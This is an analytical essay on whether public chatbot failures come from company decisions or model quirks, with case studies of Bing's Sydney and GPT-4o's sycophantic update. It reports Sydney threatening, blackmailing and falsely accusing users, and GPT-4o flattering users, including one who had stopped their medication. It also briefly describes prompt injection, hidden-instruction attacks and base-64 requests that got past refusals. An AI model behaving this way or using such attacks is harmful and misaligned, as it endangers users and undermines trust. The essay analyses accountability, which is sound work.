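# When an AI Model Misbehaves in Public: Company Decision or Model Quirk?

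## How a chatbot's behaviour is made, and what it means to attribute a failure

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary written language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. Their failures sometimes make the news. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, sent users threats and declarations of love. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people to an absurd degree. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X.

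People who read about a chatbot misbehaving want to know whether the company or the model caused it. To answer that, they need to know something about how a chatbot's replies are produced, because different people, at different times, have contributed to every sentence it writes.

### The layers behind an answer

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so a wrong result can usually be traced to a wrong line of code. A language model's mistakes can't be traced this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI capabilities and risks, these systems learn patterns from data by adjusting the strength of connections between very many simple processing units until the model makes fewer mistakes. The report also distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several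 models to a chat window, web access and other software. A chatbot's failure can start in the model or in the rest of the system.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The developer decides what to include and what to filter out, but strangers wrote the text, and its staff could not read all of the billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so it is the slowest stage to change. A company that dislikes something in the result will usually work on a later stage instead. A business that builds its chatbot on another company's model has no control over pretraining. Some failures do begin in pretraining. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which proposes how to investigate AI failures,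 cites the *New York Times*'s discovery that one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of the newspaper's articles because OpenAI had trained on them.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into something that answers questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the GPT-4o failure, describes the process unusually plainly. The developer first trains the model on example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each kind of score is called a reward signal. One signal may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer, and the mix and relative weight of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The company chooses the signals but has much less control over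 what the model learns from them, and OpenAI concedes that each signal "has its quirks". New rounds of post-training take time, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year. Returning to an older version is quicker, and took about 24 hours in April 2025.

The system prompt is text that the company running a product places before every conversation to instruct the model on its role, its tone and what to avoid. That company may be the model's developer or a business that rents the model. The prompt is quick to change. When GPT-4o's flattery became obvious, OpenAI altered the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began the slower rollback of the model on the Monday. Small edits can have large effects. In an interview for Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said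 that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Mistakes are also easy to introduce. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and taxes, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Ordinary code, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles the text for the model and connects the model to tools, and it can have bugs like any other software.

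Many chatbots also read material such as web pages, emails or social media posts while answering. Outsiders write most of it, so a chatbot's behaviour may shift from one hour to the next without the company changing anything. The company does control which sources the system can reach and how the system treats them, and it can cut off a source quickly. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data. Microsoft had no control over the attacker's email, but it controlled the software that let an email act as an instruction. Retrieval can also expose a tendency that comes from another layer. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 often searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. The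 Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had given no official instruction to follow Musk's views, and that several people, including the computer scientist Simon Willison, had reproduced the behaviour.

The user's own words are the layer the company controls least, and it can only prepare the model for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's document on how its models should behave, part of which ranks instructions by authority. Neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override a hard safety rule, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb. They can override many defaults, so a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one. How reliably a model follows this ranking depends on its training. Some models have complied with malicious requests they would normally refuse when the user encoded them in base-64,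 a way of writing data as a string of letters and numbers.

Some systems then run the answer through an output filter, separate software that looks for harmful content and blocks it. The company controls the filter and can adjust it without retraining the model. But the filter cannot remove the model's tendency to produce harmful answers, so a harmful answer in a form the filter's designers did not expect may still get through.

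The company alone decides whether to release a model. Before an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the model, checks safety, and runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. People then weigh the results. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off with the April 2025 update, but the numbers looked good and OpenAI launched it. OpenAI later described that decision as "the wrong call". A company can reverse a release in about a day or switch the chatbot off. xAI disabled Grok 16 hours after a faulty update went live, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

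These differences in speed can mislead anyone trying to work out the cause of a failure, because a company in a hurry will patch whichever layer it can change fastest. A prompt edit that works is therefore weak evidence that the prompt was at fault. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept bringing up goblins in its metaphors. The company had traced the habit to a reward signal in training, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but it still added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

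### Cause and responsibility

Asking "who did it?" mixes up two questions. Causal attribution means finding which part of a system, if changed, would have prevented the behaviour. Responsibility attribution means judging whether the company knew or should have known of the risk and could have acted on it.

Several parts can pass the causal test at once. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, to send a user's private information to a stranger. Better screening of incoming text would have prevented this, and so would blocking the page. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from aviation and other safety-critical fields. They sort the causes into system factors (training and design choices), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information at hand) and what they call cognitive errors,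 meaning visible breakdowns such as overlooking an important input. They are careful not to claim that an agent has a human-like mind. On their account, the errors are the causes closest to the incident, but they arise from the system and its context. Saying "the model did it" therefore describes only the last cause, not what led to it.

The cause of a failure can also differ from the reason a company is responsible for it. If xAI's account of the May 2025 incident is right, one unauthorised edit caused Grok's remarks about South Africa, but xAI's responsibility depends on the fact that someone was able to make such an edit. xAI's remedy is consistent with this, since it promised measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review.

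A chatbot's misbehaviour can be both a quirk of the model and the result of a company decision. A quirk is a behaviour nobody asked for that a model picked up in training, and the company designed the training. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its models should talk about goblins, but people there did decide to reward answers that suited a "Nerdy" personality, and that reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. Cases differ in how directly the company's choice led to the result and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

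OpenAI lists several ways its models can come to depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the document or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. The company argues that a public statement of intended behaviour helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". For example, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, so people could see that GPT-4o's flattery went against OpenAI's stated policy. But a statement of intent cannot identify the cause of a failure, and the Model Spec leaves out much of the product around the model.

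Sorting failures by cause gives four classes.

| Class | What marks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed or permitted | The company told the system to behave this way, or knew that it would and let it | In February 2025 Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation |
| Unintended effect of a change | Staff changed something for another purpose and the behaviour followed | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
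| Learned property discovered late | The model picked up the behaviour in training and people recognised it only later | The goblin habit |
| Cause still unknown | People can observe the behaviour, perhaps reproduce it, but nobody has established what produces it | Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts, when users first reported them |

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. An xAI engineer said that an employee had pushed the February 2025 instruction believing it would help, and that it was out of line with the company's values. It still counts as an instruction, since a person wrote it and the system followed it. A case can also move between classes as evidence emerges: OpenAI measured a rise in mentions of goblins in November 2025 but found the reward signal behind it only months later. Nor does the class settle how much the company is to blame, since an unintended effect may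 result from gross carelessness and a company may have good reasons for a behaviour it permits.

### Five questions about responsibility

To get from cause to responsibility, one has to ask what the people involved could do and what they knew.

1. Control: which layer did the failure come from, and who could change it?
2. Foreseeability: could a competent developer have expected it?
3. Prior warnings: did a report, complaint, test result or published finding point to the failure before it happened?
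4. Testing: did the company skip a test that would have caught the problem, or overrule one that did?
5. Response: how quickly did the company act, did it fix the cause or only the symptom, and what did it disclose?

A less notorious case illustrates these classes. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had become worse at its job. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. In one, on March 4, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because the higher setting sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic had complete control over this change and could foresee the loss of quality, since its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting. It explained its reasons to users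 in a message inside the product. Users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic at first made the setting easier to find, then restored the old default on April 7, 34 days after the change. This was a permitted behaviour, whereas the other two changes had effects that nobody at Anthropic intended, so what users experienced as a single decline had causes of two different classes.

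Foreseeability needs more care than the other questions because the answer depends on how one describes the event. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) takes an example from negligence law, which concerns whether someone took reasonable care. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court imposed liability even though nobody could have foreseen the rat, because an explosion is the kind of accident to expect from gasoline near a flame.

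Rane applies this to AI. Developers know that models sometimes behave erratically, so erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk, and a company should deploy a model only with reasonable precautions, if at all. The bizarre form of a particular failure is then no excuse. This is a good answer to a company that says it could not have predicted the details. Taken literally, though, "the model will do something strange" covers every possible failure, and if every failure is foreseeable, foreseeability no longer separates a careful developer from a careless one. The kind of failure has to be defined narrowly enough to suggest a precaution. Sycophancy is narrow enough, since OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while before April 2025 and a company that expects flattery can test for it. A tendency to bring up goblins is a harder case. Hardly anyone would test for that, although a developer might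 reasonably check whether rewarding one personality was changing the model's style elsewhere.

### How to test a cause

The basic method, as in any laboratory, is to change one layer, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. If the chatbot misbehaves with a certain line in the system prompt and stops when only that line is removed, the line is a cause. Engineers call such a removal an ablation.

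One answer on each side is never enough. Chance normally plays a part when a model picks its words, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an unwanted phrase turns up in 2 of 100 answers under an old prompt and in 3 of 100 under a new one. The standard error of the difference between two such rates, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

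where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of answers from each version. Here it comes to about 2.2 percentage points, against a gap of 1 point, so the comparison shows nothing. With 10,000 answers from each version and the same rates it falls to about 0.22 points, and the gap is unmistakable. Rare behaviour is harder still. A response that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has roughly a 90% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000, yet a product with a million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times daily.

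The rest of the Claude Code investigation shows that this method depends on what engineers measure. Before releasing Opus 4.7, a wordy new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, this time with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after it shipped. The same experiment with the earlier evaluations would have missed the drop.

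The remaining fault was hard to isolate. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, so staff who tried to reproduce the complaints often saw nothing wrong. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The three changes were also affecting different users on different dates, and the early complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

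Causes can also work in combination, which a test of one change at a time will miss. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions of the system, and ten changes would take 1,024. When the suspected cause is a reward signal, each version would need its own round of training, so companies use indirect comparisons instead. In the goblin case, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words to see which the suspected reward scored higher. It also tracked whether the habit grew in samples without the personality prompt. These checks give good evidence of a link, though weaker than training a second model without the reward and comparing the two.

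Outsiders can seldom do any of this. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need: complete logs of the system's inputs and outputs, the exact version of the model, its settings, records of recent changes, and sometimes access to the model itself. Developers hold nearly all of it. They have some legitimate reasons to withhold it, such as trade secrets and users' privacy, but they also have little incentive to share findings that embarrass them. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely contain such records. The evidence can also be deleted over time. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Once a company has withdrawn a faulty version, outsiders can't generate new samples from it.

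Outsiders can sometimes establish that a chatbot's behaviour has changed. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit of Claude Code by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the assistant reads a file or runs a command. She found that the assistant had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings closely match the symptoms in Anthropic's later post-mortem, a company's published account of what caused a failure. Anthropic provided the explanation that three particular changes caused these symptoms.

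Partial disclosure leaves a similar gap. After the July 2025 posts, xAI published Grok's system prompt and said its own ablations had identified the lines at fault. Outsiders could read the prompt, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out that xAI had released little about Grok's training data or how that data shapes the model's values. The article dismissed the company's explanation as flimsy and cited against it Musk's stated wish to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts". That wish is evidence of what Musk wanted from the chatbot, but finding out whether the lines xAI named were enough to produce the posts would require testing the July version of Grok with and without them.

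## Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released under that name. Microsoft first offered the new Bing as a limited preview with a waitlist and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks.

The strange answers began almost at once. On February 8 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which contained its internal code name, Sydney. He used prompt injection, a message that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same the next day and posted the result on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot five days later what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".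 It also wrote that "my rules are more important than not harming you".

In other, more extreme conversations, the chatbot told an editor at The Verge that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with them and then murdered them. It threatened to blackmail and "ruin" the philosopher Seth Lazar, and it accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s. The best-known conversation lasted two hours and appeared in the *New York Times* on February 16. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in this conversation the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was "not happily married".

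### The complaint from India

A few days later, people found a complaint about Sydney from before the launch. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Gupta said it became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes another line from the thread, "I do not need or want your feedback."

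On December 5, a user other than Gupta posted an argument with the chatbot about who owned Twitter, which Futurism described. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran the company, which Elon Musk had bought, and accused the user of spreading disinformation. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative answering the thread asked whether it was about "a Bing issue".

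The transcripts are probably genuine, although journalists could not verify them and Microsoft did not comment to Mollman on Gupta's exchange. The thread went up eleven weeks before the launch, so a forger would have had to guess how the chatbot would write in February. Microsoft also confirmed that it had tested a chatbot called Sydney in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and grew more aggressive as the conversation went on, so the transcripts do not show sudden, unprovoked abuse.

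Microsoft's managers seem not to have known about the thread. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, tweeted on February 19 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Matsakis, he later conceded that the team's analysis had missed some complaints.

Microsoft officially replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If Gupta had been talking to a different model, the argument goes, the complaint was weak evidence about the one Microsoft launched in February. This argument has some merit, because replacing the model under a chatbot can remove old faults and introduce new ones, so a test of one model doesn't show how the next will behave.

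But the reply only partly weakens the complaint. It gives the date when testing began, but not which model Gupta was using two years later. Even if the models differed, both gave the same kind of belittling answer when a user objected to their behaviour. Microsoft may have carried something over from one version to the next, such as instructions or training examples, in which case the cause lay in a part of the system that Microsoft controlled. Or language models of that period may have tended to turn hostile during quarrels, in which case Microsoft should have expected the new model to do it too. Either way, Microsoft could have learned from the thread what to test on the new model before releasing it.

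### Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without approval?

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Three people or groups from OpenAI's side have since claimed that Microsoft bypassed the board in India. If they are right, the "earlier models" reply may also be wrong.

In a June 2024 *New York Times* article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this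 in the same article, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

Two later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who drew on insiders. In her account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the board. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports her testimony that some test versions had launched in India through the Microsoft partnership without initial safety or board approval.

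These accounts may not be independent. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, and all three could go back to the same conversations inside OpenAI. Campbell's testimony was public and open to challenge in court, but it concerned "ChatGPT test versions", which is not quite what the others described. Still, with three accounts of an unapproved test against a spokesman's general denial, the claim is more likely true than not.

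Microsoft (2023) told the UK government, ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit, that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. Shaw's "predecessor" may be the same process under an earlier name. Either way, a review process existed in 2022, but it is unclear whether its rules covered a small regional test or only a full release.

Even if the claim is true, nobody has shown that Gupta was talking to GPT-4 on November 23, since none of these accounts gives the dates of the test. Kokotajlo's statement that reports of strange behaviour reached the safety board before the wide release is more damaging, though he is the only source for it. If it is true, people with the power to delay the product had heard about the problem, whereas the forum thread shows only that someone had written about it.

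### OpenAI's reported warning

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch. According to HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer security centre, OpenAI warned about the "perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI’s technology without training it more" and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly. Roach, in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, adds that OpenAI had mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* dates the warning to early 2023, at most a few weeks before the launch.

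The *Journal*'s sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, who spoke four months after the failure, when the story made OpenAI look prudent. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want Bing to go slowly, since both companies were selling products built on the same models, but its warning could still have been right. The warning is harder to reconcile with Shaw's statement that a safety body had approved the release. The reviewers may have been looking for severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and not for rude replies from a chatbot.

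### How specific a warning must be

Almost any failure resembles some earlier event, which looks more significant in hindsight than it did at the time. An earlier forum post is therefore not enough to show that Microsoft knew. A fairer standard is whether a competent team that received the warning would have known what to test or what precaution to take. Some of the warnings about Bing meet that standard better than others.

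| Date | Warning | Who could have acted on it | What it gave them to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft's Tay chatbot posts racist messages on Twitter | Microsoft's leadership | Users who try to provoke the chatbot |
| November 23, 2022 | Gupta's forum post | Staff monitoring the Indian test | Insults after a user objects or threatens to report it |
| December 5, 2022 | Second complaint in the same thread | The same staff | Attacks on a user who corrects a mistake |
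| 2022, exact date unknown | Reports of strange behaviour, according to Kokotajlo | The joint safety board | Unclear, since the reports are not public |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's reported warning | Microsoft's management | Bizarre answers, with more training as the remedy |

Gupta's post is the most specific of these. It names the product, quotes the replies and shows what set them off. A tester could have reproduced the situation in an afternoon by arguing with the new chatbot and threatening to report it. But the post came from one angry user, in a place where no senior person was likely to look. OpenAI's warning came from the company that built the model and reached Microsoft itself, but "bizarre" is vague, and a manager could reasonably have taken it to mean wrong answers.

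Matsakis thinks that executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts but should have known that chatbots behave erratically when users provoke them. That is right about the executives but too lenient on the company. Microsoft was running a public test to learn how people got on with the chatbot, and its support forum was one place they would complain. Hostility toward users in a long argument is a narrow enough kind of failure to test for. Nobody needed to foresee that the chatbot would declare its love to a columnist, just as nobody needed to foresee the rat in the gasoline case.

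### Four explanations

Microsoft attributed the behavior to long conversations in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of use. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone.

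This makes sense given how chatbots work. With each new message, the software sends the model the earlier conversation, or as much of it as will fit, and the model writes a continuation. After thirty hostile exchanges, most of the text the model is continuing is a quarrel, and the system prompt is a small part of it. Roose's two-hour conversation and Gupta's both fit this explanation well. Length helps explain when the hostility tended to appear, but it can't fully explain why Bing was so hostile. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users by then, many of whom must have had long conversations, and people found Bing more argumentative.

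Microsoft also played down how often users would get that far, saying that the problem took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never see it. According to *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), a company spokesman said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If "messages" means the same as "questions" in the blog post, about one conversation in ten was long enough to be at risk, which is a lot for a product meant for millions of people.

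A second explanation is that the model had too little post-training, or the wrong kind. The best evidence for this is the phrase "without training it more", which the *Journal* attributed to OpenAI. It's unclear from the phrase what the extra training was supposed to fix. ChatGPT's different behavior also fits this explanation, because both products used OpenAI models and OpenAI had put much work into ChatGPT's manner. But neither company has published how the Bing model was post-trained, so outsiders can't compare its post-training with ChatGPT's.

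The system prompt is a third possible cause. It told the model that "Sydney identifies as 'Bing Search'" and that it must not disclose the name Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked text was genuine. Much of the hostility came when people asked about these rules, and Sydney's remark to von Hagen that its rules mattered more than harm reads like a distorted version of an instruction to keep them secret. So the prompt probably supplied some of the subject matter of the hostile replies. But it didn't tell the model to insult anyone, and many chatbots have confidential instructions without threatening people who ask about them.

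The fourth explanation is that Bing could search the news, which within a week included stories about Bing itself. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists the coverage by date. Ars Technica described the prompt injection on February 10, and four days later it reported how the chatbot responded when someone showed it an Ars Technica article. When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked about the bad press, the chatbot named two people it said had "harmed" it and said it wanted to sue several publications. Search results gave the chatbot real names and grievances to write about, but they can't be the root cause, because Gupta received the same kind of abuse in November, when no such coverage existed.

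The explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. Weak post-training left the model quick to take up a hostile role, long arguments drew it into that role, and the prompt and search results gave it things to be hostile about. This fits the public evidence, but nobody outside the two companies has been able to test it.

### The conversation limit as an experiment

Around February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It had cited long conversations as a cause of the chatbot's behavior, so the limit was a rough test of that explanation. Users then found it much harder to bring out Sydney, which seemed to support the explanation, though many complained that the chatbot had become useless.

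Microsoft made other changes around the same time. The chatbot began closing conversations when users asked about its feelings, saying some version of "I prefer not to continue this conversation", and Microsoft rewrote the system prompt so that the chatbot would end conversations when it disagreed with the user. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of incidents.

There is also a less obvious problem. A limit on length reduces incidents per conversation even if length has no effect on the model at all. Suppose that every reply has the same small probability $p$ of being hostile, whether it comes first or fifteenth. The chance of at least one hostile reply in a conversation of $n$ turns is then

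$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$, the chance that any one reply goes wrong, is 1%, about 14% of 15-turn conversations will include a bad reply, compared with about 5% of five-turn conversations. The limit therefore removes nearly two thirds of the bad conversations simply because there are fewer replies to go wrong. To show that long sessions make the model worse, Microsoft would need evidence that the rate per reply rises as the conversation goes on. It had the logs to check this, but did not give such a figure in the blog post or its later statements.

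Microsoft eventually raised the limit to 30 turns, twice the length at which it had said the trouble began. Roach writes that the company lifted the limit slowly as it refined the model, and Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023) reports that it took several months of work before users could again hold extended conversations without outbursts. Long conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce Sydney. The February system was also needed, which points toward the model or its prompt. Microsoft changed too much at once while fixing the problem for us to tell which.

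The tendency also survived the first restrictions. Cristiano Giardina, a developer, built a website containing a message in an invisible font, and the Sydney persona came back when Bing read the page. This suggests that the short conversation limit and the new prompt had made the behaviour harder to trigger without removing its cause.

The proper test would be to hold the same long argument with the February model many times, removing one possible cause at a time, first the secrecy rules, then web search, then the earlier turns of the conversation. Outsiders can no longer try this because in August 2024 Microsoft removed the "Creative Mode" setting, through which people could still reach the underlying model.

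### What Microsoft had learned from Tay

Microsoft had a similar problem in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that posted and replied to people on Twitter. Users deliberately provoked it, and it was soon using racist slurs and calling feminism a "cancer". Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company blamed a coordinated attack by trolls and said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

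In February 2023 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described Tay on a podcast as a catalysing event, after which the company had to "go solve all of these problems" to avoid repeating them. In its statement about the Indian tests, Microsoft also said that past lessons had helped shape its AI principles. Its work on this included a 27-page document, published in 2022, on how to apply those principles to its products.

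Tay picked up offensive material from its conversations with the public, so a group of hostile users could spoil it for everyone. Sydney became hostile within a single conversation, and one user's quarrel did not affect the next user except through what reached the web. Checking Bing for Tay's flaw, learning from strangers, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

People looking for entertainment had ruined Microsoft's previous famous chatbot, Tay, which showed that when a large company releases a chatbot, some people will spend hours trying to make it misbehave. In its first account of Sydney, Microsoft presented this as a surprise. It described the provocation as a "non-trivial scenario" and said it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment". The designers of a search engine would understandably expect questions about holidays and sports scores, but Microsoft's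 surprise is harder to understand after Tay.

### Responsibility

Microsoft has a better defense than the headlines suggested. It released the chatbot as a preview and said it needed feedback. In the first week, 71% of user ratings of its AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before the release and built new ways of measuring them, much of it "without precedent". When the failures appeared, Microsoft acknowledged them within about a week and restricted the product within ten days. Most of the people who reported threats were journalists and enthusiasts who had set out to test the chatbot's limits, and it could not carry out any of the threats.

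Microsoft's main defence was that this kind of problem only shows up in use. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, making the same argument to Axios: "You have to get it out and test it with people." This is a good argument for a trial with real users, but Microsoft had already run one in India, and it had produced transcripts of the problem. If only users can find these faults, it is all the more important to read what they write.

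OpenAI built the underlying model, and Microsoft chose the prompt, the search connection, the length of conversations and the release date. Microsoft took only days to introduce the five-turn limit, so it could have launched with that limit and raised it gradually. The kind of failure was foreseeable from Tay and the Indian complaints, though its theatrical form was not. An earlier public warning was specific but obscure. A prominent private warning was also reported, but it was vague.

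Microsoft did worst at testing. Smith's description makes clear that the company tested a good deal, yet it wrote that it found the 15-question pattern after the launch. It had apparently not tried enough long, bad-tempered conversations to notice the pattern before then. Microsoft responded quickly and dealt with the symptom, but it was less open about the cause. As Matsakis notes, it did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India.

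Sydney's hostility was a quirk that nobody at Microsoft asked for, and it is unclear from the public evidence which layer of the system produced it. If Kokotajlo is right that the safety board had heard about the strange behaviour and let the release go ahead, the case is somewhat closer to a failure that the companies permitted. Even without that claim, Microsoft is responsible for launching a chatbot whose hostility test users had reported to the company eleven weeks earlier.

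## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

Microsoft's chatbot turned on people who disagreed with it. Two years later OpenAI released a model that agreed with nearly everyone.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more serious case, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through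 the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

After watching the reaction over the weekend, OpenAI patched the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a short explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison called the explanation "relatively thin". On May 2 the company published a much fuller post-mortem, admitting that the update had gone beyond flattery to fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

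The public record is far better here than for Sydney. It includes the post-mortem and the *Times* investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on what the company's testers said before the launch.

### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

The update combined several changes, including a new way of using user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. As one example of how these might have caused the problem, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

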